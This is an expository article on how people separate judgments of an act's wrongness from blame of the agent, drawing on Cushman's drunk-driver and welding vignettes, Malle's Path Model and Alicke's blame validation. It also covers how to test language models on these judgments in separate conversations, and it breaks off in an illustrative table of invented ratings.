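# Do Language Models Distinguish Wrong Actions from Blameworthy Agents?

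## Judging acts and judging agents

People who hear of a harmful act can judge both how wrong the act was and how much the person who did it is to blame. These judgments usually match. Psychologists study cases where they differ, and researchers now give similar cases to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to see whether the models also judge wrongness and blame differently.

The psychologist Fiery Cushman's *Crime and punishment* (2008) illustrates the separation with two drivers, Hal and Peter, who both drive home drunk from a bar and lose control of their cars. Hal hits a neighbour's tree, while Peter hits and kills a girl playing in the snow. On Cushman's figures for Massachusetts, Hal can expect a $250 fine and Peter between two and a half and fifteen years in prison.

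The gap comes from where the girl happened to be, not from anything either man knew or wanted. This makes it a case of moral luck, the dependence of moral judgment on outcomes that the agent did not control. But equal treatment is no more comfortable, since a $250 ticket for killing a child seems absurd, and so does a prison term for hitting a tree. Cushman suggests that the two men behaved equally wrongly and still deserve different punishments. These judgments contradict each other only if "how wrong?" and "how much punishment?" are the same question.

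### Five judgments

| Judgment | What it is a judgment of | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | An act | How wrong was the behaviour? |
| Permissibility | An act, measured against what the rules allow | Was the behaviour permissible or forbidden? |
| Responsibility | An agent's accountability for an event | How far does this person answer for what happened? |
| Blame | An agent, for an act or an outcome | How much blame does this person deserve? |
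| Punishment | The sanction an agent should receive | How much punishment should this person get? |

Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, lists four meanings of "responsibility": having caused something, having a duty, being able to make moral decisions, and deserving blame. He notes that moral psychologists have almost entirely stopped using the word because it is so ambiguous. Here it means accountability, which can be high while blame is low. A captain who throws cargo overboard to save her crew is accountable for the loss, but few people would blame her for it.

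Malle distinguishes four classes of moral judgment. *Evaluations* are reactions of good or bad to anything, including a broken leg. *Norm judgments* are about what is permissible, required or forbidden, and typically concern intentional acts not yet performed. *Wrongness judgments* classify an intentional act, already done, as a breach of a moral norm, and they take into account what the agent had in mind. *Blame judgments* draw on the most information: the outcome, who caused it, whether the agent meant it and for what reasons, and whether the agent could and should have prevented it. People can therefore blame someone for an accident, though they mostly don't judge accidents to be morally wrong. In a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong" from a large corpus of American English, Malle found only one that referred to arguably unintentional behaviour. He also searched for questions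 beginning "How wrong was what" and found none, although it is natural to ask how much blame someone deserves for what happened.

Blame also requires more justification in conversation than a judgment of wrongness does. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) point out in *A Theory of Blame* that a speaker can call something "just wrong" and decline to explain. But a speaker who says a man deserves blame has to be able to cite something about him, for instance that he caused the harm or could have stopped it.

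Malle leaves punishment out of his four classes because he treats it as a sanction that rests on moral judgments. Permissibility is harder to place because Malle separates it from wrongness, but Cushman's participants, who rated acts already done, gave nearly the same pattern of answers for both. Malle suspects that participants in other studies with similar results read "permissible" as "not wrong" because they were asked to rate a finished act on a sliding scale.

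### Justification and excuse

Justifications and excuses bear differently on judgments of acts and judgments of agents. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin (1961) distinguished these two kinds of defence in the essay "A Plea for Excuses", in *Philosophical Papers*. Suppose someone drops a tea-tray. If he says that an emotional storm was about to break out in the room, he admits that dropping the tray was his doing but maintains that it was sensible, which is a justification. If he says that there was a wasp, he concedes that dropping the tray was bad but denies that it was fully his doing, which is an excuse. Austin observes that few excuses clear a person altogether, since someone who pleads clumsiness still gets some of the blame.

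Given this distinction, a good justification should lower judgments of both wrongness and blame, since it leaves no wrong act to blame anyone for. A good excuse should lower blame but leave wrongness roughly unchanged. Malle's example of a justification is a father who hurts his daughter while plucking sea urchin spines out of her foot. Malle notes that justifications appear to affect wrongness judgments, but that as of 2021 nobody had direct evidence of this.

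Some defences are hard to classify as either excuses or justifications. A man who pleads provocation may mean that rage took over, so that he was hardly acting of his own accord, or that the other person's conduct entitled him to hit back. Austin found it uncertain which of these the plea means. In *Excuses, Excuses*, which builds on Austin's essay, the philosopher Marcia Baron reports that writers still struggle to agree on what separates excuses from justifications, though both exculpate. A test story about provocation therefore lacks the fairly clear expected answer that a story about self-defence or insanity has.

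Austin also noticed that "blame" has two senses. Blaming someone for breaking a vase can mean disapproving of the breakage, or it can mean holding that person responsible for a breakage that everyone agrees was bad. In the first sense, a question about blame is almost a question about wrongness, so a person or model that gives blame and wrongness the same rating may simply be using "blame" in that sense.

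### Wrong without blame, and blame without wrong

In the less controversial kind of case, an agent does something wrong but has an excuse and so is not to blame. A man who attacks a stranger during a psychotic episode has done something wrong, but he may deserve no blame. People distinguish wrongness from blame without any philosophical prompting. Malle and colleagues quote a participant in an earlier study who morally objected to sex between men but said she did not blame the men.

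People disagree about whether anyone can deserve blame without having acted wrongly. In one of Cushman's stories, Jenny, a student in a sculpture class, welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She does not think the heat will travel down the metal, but it does, and it burns her partner's hand. Cushman found that people assign a little blame for accidents like this, and do so more readily than they call the behaviour wrong, so this appears to be blame without a wrong act.

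There are at least two objections to this. The first is that people may use "blame" in a merely causal sense, as when they blame the rain for a cancelled picnic. Cushman reasonably replies that the punishment people recommend also depends on the outcome, and "punish" has no merely causal sense. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that people may think Jenny should have known about hot metal. In that case she did do something wrong by failing to take care, and the question about her behaviour did not cover that failure. Malle describes blame for accidents in these terms, as depending on whether the agent could and should have prevented the harm. On his account Jenny's case is one of negligence, and whether it shows blame without wrongdoing depends on whether negligence counts as a wrong act.

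### Putting a story to a model

The Jenny story is a vignette, a short story whose details a researcher varies one at a time. Its versions differ in whether Jenny wants to burn her partner, whether she believes the weld will burn her partner, and whether the partner is burned or happens to let go in time. That makes eight versions, and Cushman wrote eight versions for each of eight settings, 64 stories in all. When two versions differ in only one detail, a difference in their average ratings suggests that the detail affected participants' judgments. Participants answered on a seven-point scale, which for wrongness ran from "Not at all" through "Somewhat" to "Very much". Each person answered only one kind of question, so nobody could adjust a blame rating to fit an earlier wrongness rating.

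To test a language model, the researcher prompts it with the story, a question and a scale, and records its answer. The researcher must also choose several settings that hardly arise with people.

One is how much of the questionnaire the model sees at a time. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) distinguish three arrangements in *QSTN*, a software package for giving questionnaires to models: a new conversation for each question, all the questions in sequence in one conversation, or all of them in a single prompt. When they simulated an American political survey on ten open models, the arrangement changed the results. For Llama-3.3-70B, the spread of answers within groups of respondents was about 8% closer to the human spread with a single prompt than with separate conversations. This doesn't justify using a single prompt in moral experiments, because the answers can still influence one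 another even if they resemble people's more closely overall.

The response scale can also affect the ratings. Kreutner and colleagues report that 67% of the models in an earlier experiment chose the middle option significantly more often when a five-point scale offered one, and 89% did so on an eleven-point scale. Those were mostly small models from 2024 or before. Cushman's scale also has a midpoint, so a model's ratings might cluster at "Somewhat" for reasons unrelated to Jenny's case. Yes/no questions avoid the midpoint but create a worse problem because they can miss small differences in blame. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, put pairs of yes/no questions to a small Qwen model and found its answers close to certain for 17 of 18 pairs. If a model is already sure of "yes", a bad outcome that makes the agent slightly more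 blameworthy will not show in its answer.

A model generates text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 it gives nearly the same answer every time, so there is little point in repeating a question. For this reason, *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) kept each model's default temperature and ran every trial in a separate session. Researchers cannot always choose the temperature. According to *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-5-nano and gpt-5.2 accept only a temperature of 1. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reran a vignette experiment first done on people. It tuned the temperature of two models until their answers varied about as much as the human ones, and for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash it adjusted the amount of reasoning instead.

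*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes repeated answers from one model as draws from a single source, which make a result look more certain than it is if a researcher counts them as separate participants. For example, *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, has 225 vignettes. Counting every run separately would have produced 6,750 observations and made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. The number of different vignettes limits what such a test can establish, however often the model answers each one.

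### Why the two questions need separate conversations

Asking two questions together can hide a difference, as a Gallup poll from September 1997 shows. Kang recounts that Gallup asked half its respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and then whether Al Gore was, and asked the other half in the reverse order. Of the people asked about Clinton first, 50% called him honest, while 68% of those asked about Gore first called Gore honest, a gap of 18 points. Among people asked about each man second, the figures were 57% for Clinton and 60% for Gore, a gap of three points.

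A language model's earlier answer can push its later answer toward the same response or the opposite one. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) placed a "Yes" or a "No" in the model's own earlier turn and measured how this shifted its answer to a different question about the same thing, for example whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. Across 22 models whose parameters anyone can download, the share of question pairs in which the first answer pulled the second toward the same response ranged from 12% to 100%. In one Qwen model, that share rose from 12% to 81% when Armstrong changed only the standing instructions, from answering as a survey respondent to answering as a helpful assistant.

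If the same effects occur with moral questions, a verdict of "very wrong" might raise one model's blame rating, hiding a real difference between its wrongness and blame ratings, or lower another's, creating a false difference. This is an extrapolation, because Armstrong used inserted yes/no answers, few of them about morals. But an earlier score can shift numerical ratings too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, graded fixed texts from 0 to 5. When the prompt mentioned a low score, supposedly from a previous round but actually drawn at random, seven of the eight gave lower grades. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's grades dropped by 0.7 points on average. The researchers tried remedies on one model and task, and neither a warning to disregard the earlier score nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the shift.

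A subtler risk is that someone who is asked "How wrong was it?" and then immediately "How much blame does she deserve?" may infer that the questioner expects two different answers. Malle warns that study participants interpret questions in context, and that asking several questions does not guarantee several distinct judgments. A model trained on human conversation could plausibly respond to the same cue. Asking each question in a separate conversation removes the cue.

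With that in place, the question about language models is whether the same facts move a model's two judgments by different amounts, as they do in people. For the outcome, write $W$ for the average wrongness rating and $B$ for the average blame rating, each on the same scale and each from its own conversations. The quantity of interest is

$$D = (B_{\text{harm}} - B_{\text{no harm}}) - (W_{\text{harm}} - W_{\text{no harm}}).$$

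Suppose a model rates both drivers 6 for wrongness, but rates Hal 4 and Peter 6 for blame. Then $D$ is 2, and the outcome has changed only blame. If a model gives both drivers 6 for wrongness and 5 for blame, $D$ is 0. Its wrongness and blame ratings differ, but the girl's death changes neither. In people, $D$ for outcomes is positive. To calculate $D$ for an excuse, we replace the harm case with the excused version and the no-harm case with the unexcused version. This $D$ should be negative, because an excuse lowers blame more than wrongness. The top of the scale can distort $D$. If a model already rates drunk driving 7 for wrongness when the car hits a tree, that rating cannot rise when the car hits a child, so a positive $D$ may reflect only the limit of the scale.

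## How people separate wrongness from blame

Before 2008, two groups of psychologists disagreed about how adults judge someone who does harm. Researchers in the tradition of Jean Piaget, who studied how children's moral thinking develops, held that adults judge mainly by intentions and will condemn a malicious act even if it causes no harm. Attribution theorists, who study how people explain one another's behaviour, held that adults first work out who caused the harm, and blame nobody if there was none. Cushman noticed that the two groups had mostly asked different questions. Piaget's successors tended to ask whether somebody had behaved badly, wrongly or naughtily, while attribution theorists asked about blame, responsibility and punishment. If people answer those questions by different rules, each group could be right about the questions it asked.

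### Four questions about the same stories

Cushman's stories vary belief and desire separately. Earlier studies had typically merged the two, so nobody could tell which mattered more. Separating them produces some odd versions of the welding story. In one, Jenny expects the heat to burn her partner but only wants to join the metal. In another, she wants to burn her partner but doesn't believe the weld will do it.

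A different group of 160 visitors to a Harvard website answered each question. Each visitor read eight stories, one from every setting (a carnival, a dentist's office and so on), and saw each combination of belief, desire and consequence once. Experiment 1 covered wrongness and blame, and Experiment 2 covered permissibility and punishment. Cushman averaged the ratings for each story, then calculated the share of the variation within each setting that came from belief, from desire and from consequence.

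| Question | Belief | Desire | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Whether anyone got hurt had little effect on people's judgments of wrongness or permissibility, but it explained about a fifth of the variation in their judgments of blame and punishment. This difference is the main evidence that people's $D$ for outcomes is positive.

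The percentages make the contrast look starker than it is in the ratings themselves. Half the stories have each detail and half lack it, so a detail's share depends on the square of the difference it makes:

$$\text{share} = \frac{16\,d^2}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $d$ is the difference in average rating between the 32 stories with the detail and the 32 without it, and $SS_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of the squared distances between each story's rating and the average for its setting. The square root of the ratio of two shares compares the effects of the two details in rating points. For wrongness, the consequence made about a fifth as much difference as the agent's belief ($\sqrt{3/62} \approx 0.22$). For blame, it made about two thirds as much ($\sqrt{22/50} \approx 0.66$), so even there people cared more about what Jenny expected than about what happened. The shares are based on averages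 over at least ten people, so they leave out most of the disagreement between individuals.

People's ratings of wrongness and blame differed most for failed attempts. When Jenny wanted and expected to burn her partner, but the partner happened to let go and avoided the burn, the lack of harm lowered ratings of blame more than ratings of wrongness. In accidents, the burn raised blame more than wrongness, but the difference was smaller. Punishment ratings showed the same pattern as blame ratings in both cases.

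Belief had more effect than desire on all four questions. In Cushman's example, someone who serves a guest a cake they believe is poisonous does wrong even if they wish the guest no harm, while someone who hopes the cake is poisonous, without believing at all that it is, arguably does nothing wrong. He adds that participants may have inferred desires from beliefs. A reader who learns that Jenny expected to burn her partner and welded anyway may well doubt that she only wanted to join the metal.

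### When something else causes the harm

Cushman found that people blamed Jenny more when she believed the weld would burn her partner, and that the increase was about the same whether or not her partner was burned. Attribution theorists would have expected a different result, because they hold that blame requires both a harm that the agent caused and a bad state of mind. On their view, Jenny's beliefs should matter a great deal if she burns her partner and not at all if nobody gets hurt, which would produce a large statistical interaction between consequence and belief. Cushman detected only a few interactions for blame, and each explained less than 0.1% of the variation.

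He suspected that people look for a cause only when there is a harm to explain. Experiment 3 tested this by including a harm in every story and varying whether the agent caused it. In the new version of a failed attempt, Jenny's partner lets go of the metal in time but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and is burned anyway.

Causation now explained 56% of the variation in blame, while belief explained 25% and desire only 3%. For punishment, causation and belief explained 36% each. The results for wrongness hardly changed, with belief explaining 64%, desire 18% and causation 6%. The previously missing interaction also appeared, but only for blame and punishment, where people gave more weight to the agent's belief when the agent had caused the harm.

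Blame was also much lower overall than in Experiment 1. A person who tries and fails to hurt someone gets less blame if the victim is harmed in some other way than if the victim escapes unhurt. This is hard to defend, since Jenny does and intends the same thing in both stories. Cushman calls the effect "blame blocking" and argues that the second piece of metal wasn't simply distracting people from Jenny, because a distraction should have reduced wrongness ratings too. Wrongness ratings did fall by a small but statistically significant amount, so distraction may explain part of the effect.

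Experiment 4 removed some other weaknesses by having each participant read a single story and choose a prison sentence, from none to life, so nobody had to interpret "very much" punishment. In the story, a runner named Brown firmly believes that his rival, Smith, has a fatal allergy to poppy seeds, and sprinkles some on Smith's salad. Smith is not allergic to poppy seeds. In one version, he eats the salad and is fine. In the other, the salad already contains hazelnuts, which he is allergic to, and he dies.

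Of the 200 people who read that Smith died, 34.5% gave Brown no prison time, compared with 19.5% of the 200 who read that he survived. In a repeat with 100 people per version, the figures were 45% and 16%. Among participants who sent Brown to prison, sentence length did not differ reliably between the versions. The hazelnuts seem to have led some people to let Brown off entirely, without making the rest more lenient.

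### One process or two

Cushman explains these results with a two-process model of moral judgment. In the causal process, people start from a harmful outcome, look for whoever caused it and condemn that person. In the mental-state process, they start from an action and condemn the agent for expecting or wanting harm. Judgments of wrongness and permissibility depend almost entirely on the mental-state process, whereas judgments of blame and punishment depend on both processes, which can conflict. When Smith dies, people look for the cause and find the hazelnuts, which clears Brown, and some never consider what he was trying to do. When Smith survives, there is no death to explain, so people judge Brown by his intentions.

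The missing interactions in Experiment 1 rule out a single process in which causing harm is a condition of blame. They do not rule out a single process in which people add up the considerations:

$$B = aM + cC$$

In this formula, $M$ measures how bad the agent's state of mind was, $C$ is 1 if the agent caused harm and 0 otherwise, and $a$ and $c$ are the weights that people give to each. The formula has no interaction term, so it fits Experiment 1 well. But Brown causes no harm whether Smith lives or dies, so $C$ is 0 in both versions. $M$ is also the same, so the formula predicts that Brown will get the same blame in both. The evidence against the adding-up account is blame blocking, so the case for two processes depends heavily on whether blame blocking is real.

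The replications are mixed. In *Outcomes Speak Louder than Actions?*, Prochownik and Cushman (2019) found the effect across 16 new stories with 1,280 American participants, and again with the story of the two runners. In the runners story, 35% gave Brown no prison time when Smith died, compared with 18% when he survived. They also checked whether people had taken "How much prison time does Brown deserve?" to mean prison time for Smith's death, for which Brown deserves none. About 19% of those who read that Smith died said they had understood it this way. Without them, the gap shrank to 28% against 18%, which was still significant.

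The remaining gap came mainly from people who took the question to cover both the attempt and the death. Malle and colleagues proposed that such people average high blame for the attempt with low blame for the death. But when Prochownik and Cushman asked this group to sentence Brown for the attempt alone, 40% gave him no sentence, close to the 43% who gave him none for the attempt and death together. This counts against averaging, though participants answered the extra questions after they sentenced Brown and may have wanted their answers to be consistent.

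*Blame Blocking and Expertise Effects Revisited* (Prochownik, Wiegmann and Horvath, 2021), a later German study of 1,260 people, mostly failed to find blame blocking. The participants included law students, other students and people who had never attended university. They gave average sentences of 8.0 years when the victim died and 7.9 years when he survived. The effect appeared only among the people without university education, and in only one of the two stories. The researchers had made the two versions of each story more alike in length and detail, and participants typed in a sentence, whereas earlier participants had picked one from a list. Either change could have removed the effect, as could a difference between German and American participants. Prochownik and colleagues also mention a then-unpublished study that did find blame blocking with closely matched stories.

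If blame blocking depends on how the stories are written, a single process that adds up weighted factors could be enough to explain people's judgments. Wrongness and blame would still differ, because people could give causation almost no weight when judging wrongness and substantial weight when judging blame. The results of Experiments 1 and 2 are therefore a safer standard than blame blocking for testing a language model.

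Research on children gives the two-process model some independent support. *Mental states*, a review by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) of when people consider a wrongdoer's mind, reports that children begin to call accidents less naughty than deliberate harms at four or five, but base punishment on outcomes until about seven. People may therefore start judging by outcomes early and continue to do so after they also begin judging by intentions.

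### The Path Model of Blame

The 64 welding-type stories leave out much of what people normally consider before they blame someone. Malle and colleagues object that Cushman's model predicts low blame for all unintended harm, even though people blame a careless driver far more than an unlucky one. They add that the model has no place for reasons. Someone who kills in self-defence may both expect and want to hurt the attacker, yet few people would blame her as they would a murderer. Their own account, the Path Model of Blame, describes blame as the result of a series of questions:

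1. Has something happened that violates a norm?
2. Did a person or group cause it? If not, people may be sad or angry but have nobody to blame.
3. Did the agent do it intentionally?
4. If so, what were the agent's reasons, and do they justify the act?
5. If not, should the agent have prevented the event, and could the agent have done so?

Nobody considers both of the last two questions about the same act, because the answer on intention determines which one applies.

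Malle and colleagues illustrate the intentional branch with a man who points a gun at a petrol station cashier before a police officer overpowers him. An observer sees an attempted robbery for which the man is obviously responsible and which he obviously intended, so only the man's reasons are left to consider. Someone may have forced him into it, or he may have needed money for his wife's medical bills. The better his reasons, the less the observer blames him. The observer would also blame him less than a man who completed the robbery, because an attempt violates fewer norms and does less damage.

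A pit bull biting a child in a park is an example of the unintentional branch. The dog cannot understand norms, so the observer looks for a person whose neglect allowed the bite and finds the owner, who didn't intend it. The observer blames the owner because owners must stop their dogs from biting people and this one could have used a leash.

People can also decide that someone who caused harm unintentionally deserves no blame. At a party, Jesse mentions how healthy his 80-year-old father is, and Gina becomes very sad because her own father has just died at the same age. Malle and colleagues use this case against an older theory that people blame agents for outcomes with controllable causes. Jesse could control what he said, and it caused Gina's sadness, but he could not foresee her reaction and so could not prevent it.

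In the Path Model, some excuses come before the question of intention. An infant, or a person whose mental illness leaves them unable to understand norms or control their actions, does not fully qualify as an agent whom others can blame. Ignorance counts as an excuse later, as a reason why the agent could not have prevented the harm.

Guglielmo and Malle, who helped develop the model, tested the order of the questions by giving participants incomplete information. Participants who were told only that something bad had happened mostly asked who or what had caused it. Once they knew that a person had caused it, they asked whether it was intentional, and if they learned that it was, they asked why. The order held when participants had two seconds to accept or refuse each piece of information, so it does not require slow deliberation. The pattern was less clear for unintentional events. Participants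 often asked whether the agent could have prevented the harm, but they also asked about background details and whether anyone else was involved.

In another experiment, participants read that "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to be an accident. They then took longer to revise their judgment if they learned Eric's reason for doing it, which meant that it was no accident, than if they learned whether he could have prevented it. One would expect this if they had to reconsider whether he acted intentionally before they could weigh his reason.

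An ordinary vignette can't test this order because it presents every detail at once. A language model's final rating of Jenny might fit the Path Model perfectly even if the language model never processed the questions in sequence. To test the order, a researcher would have to withhold details and record which ones the language model requests.

The Path Model is also less specific about wrongness than about blame. Malle and colleagues leave open whether wrongness is a separate kind of judgment or just blame for an intentional act. The failed attempts in Cushman's first experiment suggest that it is separate. Those acts were all intentional, so if wrongness were the same thing as blame in such cases, the absence of harm should have lowered both ratings by the same amount, but it lowered blame more.

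### Whether the wish to blame comes first

In the accounts so far, people consider the evidence and then assign blame. *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) proposes that blame also affects how people interpret the evidence. People assess how much control an agent had over a harmful event, but they also react immediately to anything they like or dislike about the agent, the act or the result. A negative reaction then leads them to interpret the evidence to support blame, which Alicke calls blame validation. *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?* (Alicke, Rogers and Taylor, 2018), a later statement of the theory, describes people as starting from a blame hypothesis and revising the evidence to fit it.

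*Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992) gives the best-known example. Some participants read about a driver who had an accident while speeding to hide a vial of cocaine, and others read that he was speeding to hide an anniversary present for his parents. Participants more often named the driver as the main cause of the accident if he was hiding cocaine. His motive seems irrelevant to what caused the crash, so the result suggests that disapproval affected what should have been a factual judgment. Joshua Knobe's finding that people call harmful side effects intentional more readily than helpful ones has raised the suspicion that disapproval affects judgments of intention too.

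Malle and colleagues reply that the motive may be relevant. A man hiding drugs might drive faster or pay less attention than a man hiding a present, and readers of a short story will use any clue they get. They also point out that to call blame exaggerated, you need a standard for how much blame is correct, and philosophers and lawyers don't agree on one.

They also object that the distortion often goes in the wrong direction. In an experiment by Nadler and McDonnell, oxygen tanks in Sam Norton's garden shed explode and kill a teenager. Participants blame Norton more if he kept the oxygen to give illegally to football players than if he kept it for his medical equipment business, and less if he kept it for a daughter with a lung disease. A general wish to blame would not explain why a good motive lowers blame below the neutral case. Similarly, in another case, a homeowner shoots a man he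 takes for a burglar. Participants blame the homeowner about as much if the man turns out to be his daughter's boyfriend as if they learn nothing about the victim, but they blame him less if the victim really was a burglar.

Monroe and Malle tested the theory more directly by giving people new information after an initial judgment. If people want to blame, they should raise their blame ratings more readily than they lower them. In four studies, people raised and lowered their ratings equally readily, and their average final ratings matched those of people who had received all the information at the start.

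These replies count more against a general wish to blame than against bias. Malle and colleagues concede that nobody measured what Alicke's participants inferred about the speeding driver, so the innocent explanation is only a possibility. A later experiment by Monroe and Malle themselves also found something close to blame validation. According to Kupfer and colleagues, strongly partisan Americans who learned that a harm was accidental or done for a good reason reduced their blame less if the wrongdoer was on the other political side. People may revise blame fairly when they have no stake in the case, but less fairly when they dislike the person.

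Kupfer and colleagues raise a further difficulty for Alicke's view. If a bad outcome leads people to see worse intentions in the agent, wrongness ratings should rise at least as much as blame ratings, because wrongness depends more on intentions than blame does, but they hardly rise at all. Someone who favours Alicke's view could answer that people distort the evidence only when asked to blame, but that claim would need its own evidence. Researchers still dispute why outcomes affect blame, and the main rival to Alicke's explanation is that people infer negligence from bad outcomes.

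### When mental states count for less

How much weight people give to beliefs and intentions also depends on who is judging and the circumstances. Kupfer and colleagues propose that people consider a wrongdoer's mind when the benefits, such as knowing whom to trust in future, outweigh the mental effort and social risks. When working out intentions is difficult or of little use, people rely more on outcomes.

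Divided attention has the clearest effect. People doing a second task at the same time can still tell that a harm was accidental, but they judge it more harshly than people who can concentrate. Their judgments of failed attempts do not change. This may be because excusing an accident requires overriding an immediate reaction to the injury, and an attempt that hurts nobody produces no such reaction. People over about 60 also condemn accidents more than younger adults do. They are more inclined to see accidents as careless, so they may be judging that carelessness rather than ignoring the person's state of mind.

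People's relationship to a wrongdoer also affects how they judge both wrongness and blame. They judge the same misdeed as less wrong when a friend or relative commits it than when a stranger does. Kupfer and colleagues suspect that people look harder for innocent intentions in those close to them, but note that few studies have tested this directly.

Under strict liability, a court can hold people liable without proof of what they intended or foresaw. In England this applies to drunk driving, the offence that Hal and Peter both committed. Many British and American jurisdictions once excused owners the first time their dog bit someone, because the owners had no way of knowing that it was dangerous. Many now hold owners liable from the first bite. In the Path Model's terms, courts there still consider the owner's obligation to prevent harm, but not whether the owner could have foreseen it.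 One common rationale for such rules is that intentions are hard to prove in court, which fits the idea that people ignore mental states when finding out about them takes too much effort.

However, almost any pattern of judgments can look like a sensible trade-off once researchers have seen it. To test the proposal, they need to estimate the drawbacks and benefits before they collect the judgments.

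Cultures also differ in how much weight they give to mental states. Kupfer and colleagues cite a 2016 comparison by Barrett and colleagues, in which people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine gave them more weight than people in eight small-scale societies. One explanation is that people gain less from knowing whether a neighbour meant well when kinship largely decides whom they live and work with. In some Pacific societies, people also hold that nobody can truly know another person's thoughts, and they settle disputes by discussing what was done and what followed. But no society ignored mental states completely. Among the Turkana, cattle herders in East Africa, people who accuse a raider of deserting discuss his motives, such as cowardice, before they punish him. And in every society that Barrett and colleagues studied, the weight people gave to mental states varied with the story.

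Cushman's participants were volunteers on an American university's website. A model that gives outcomes more weight than they did may still resemble people elsewhere.

Intention seems to matter as much in judgments of disgusting acts, such as violations of taboos about food or sex, as in judgments of harmful ones. Early studies found that it mattered less for disgusting acts, and one proposed reason was that people treat an offender as contaminated whether or not the offence was deliberate. Kupfer and colleagues report that the difference disappeared in later studies that gave participants equally clear information about intention in both kinds of story, including one study in Iran, where purity has great moral importance. They suggest that the earlier reasoning confused disgust with moral judgment. Seeing one person stab another is horrifying even if it was an accident, but people still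 judge the stabber very differently depending on whether it was deliberate.

The question is still open. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) presents two explanations for the conflicting findings and a close replication of one of the original studies to test them. The difference may come entirely from the choice of stories, or it may be real but smaller than it first appeared. The disgusting acts in such stories can also be stranger than the harmful ones, differ in severity, and affect the agent rather than someone else. A researcher who gives a language model one story about incest and another about assault faces the same problem, because any of these features could cause a difference in the model's ratings.

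## Asking models for the judgments separately

Repeating Cushman's experiment on a language model would be simple. A researcher would give the model each of the 64 stories, ask about wrongness in one set of conversations and about blame in another, and keep everything else the same. Ten answers for each story and question would take 1,280 short conversations.

A model can match people's judgments even if its average ratings for wrongness and blame are the same. Cushman's participants rated the two about equally overall, and the difference was not statistically significant.

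### Measuring the gap

One way to summarise the result for a factor $f$, such as consequence, is to take its share of the variability in blame ratings and subtract its share of the variability in wrongness ratings:

$$G_f = s_f(\text{blame}) - s_f(\text{wrongness})$$

In people, the gap is 22 − 3 = 19 points for consequence, 50 − 62 = −12 for belief, and 13 − 21 = −8 for desire. If a model treats the two questions as one, all three gaps will be close to zero, whatever weight it gives each factor.

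The gap can mislead on its own because each share is a fraction of all the variation in that rating. Suppose harm raises both wrongness and blame by one point, a guilty belief raises wrongness by three points and blame by two, and nothing else affects either rating. Shares depend on squared differences, so harm accounts for 1/(1 + 9) = 10% of the variation in wrongness and 1/(1 + 4) = 20% of the variation in blame. The gap is ten percentage points even though harm raises both ratings equally. A researcher therefore also needs $D$, the difference in rating points, and a test of whether it is bigger than chance would produce.

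Cushman tested this by combining the wrongness and blame data and looking for an interaction between the question and each factor. His test amounts to calculating $D$ for each of the eight settings, such as the sculpture class and the dentist's office, then comparing the average with how much the values vary. For consequence, the average was about four times its standard error ($F(1,7) = 16.20$, $p = .005$). For belief and desire, it was a little over two and a half times, which was still significant.

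The same test suits language models because it counts settings rather than answers. Eight settings is a small sample, but anyone testing a model could easily write more.

Cohen's $d$, a common measure of effect size, works less well here because it divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual answers, and models' answers often vary little. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychology experiments, none of them Cushman's, on four models of that year. In one experiment, a bad outcome changed people's judgments of an agent by a $d$ of at most 0.83, compared with 1.43 to 5.97 for GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. Those models did react more strongly than people, but part of the gap in $d$ arose because their answers had only about half the spread of the human ones.

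### Keeping the conversations alike

The two sets of conversations should differ only in the question. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated the same act differently depending on the user's implied role. GPT-4.1-mini gave cheating its highest wrongness rating when the user seemed to be a casino pit boss. If a hint like that appeared only in the wrongness conversations, it could create a gap between the two sets of ratings that had nothing to do with blame. Both models are small and dated, and newer ones may be more consistent, but it takes no extra effort to keep the standing instructions and any details about the user identical.

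Each conversation should also contain only one version of a story. When GPT-4 saw only one ending, it rated the agent more negligent if that ending was bad. When Almeida and colleagues showed it both endings in one conversation, its negligence ratings no longer differed, although it still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad ending. A researcher who used only the two-ending conversations would miss the effect of the outcome on negligence ratings.

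Another problem is that the original stories may be in a model's training data, perhaps along with Cushman's results, since he put all 64 stories on a public website in 2008. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) has a design for classic psychology experiments that helps with this. It varies whether the prompt names the experiment or presents it as a routine task, and whether the model gets the textbook material or newly invented material with the same structure. For Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, for example, the new material is strings of made-up symbols to match instead of lines.

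For wrongness and blame, the equivalent would be to test new stories, each with the same eight versions, alongside the old ones. If a model shows a gap between the two judgments in the story about Jenny welding but not in the new stories, it may be reproducing a published finding. New stories can't rule this out completely, because nobody outside the companies that train the models can check the training data. Also, a paragraph that states in turn what someone wants, what she believes and what happened looks very much like a psychology experiment.

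### Matching people on both questions

Checking how well a model's ratings correlate with people's, first for wrongness and then for blame, is not a substitute for the interaction test. The invented ratings below, on a seven-point scale, show why. The human columns roughly imitate the pattern Cushman found.

| Agent expects harm | Agent wants harm | Harm occurs | People, wrongness (invented) | People, blame (invented) | Model, both questions (invented) |
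|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| No | No | Yes | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| No | Yes | No | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
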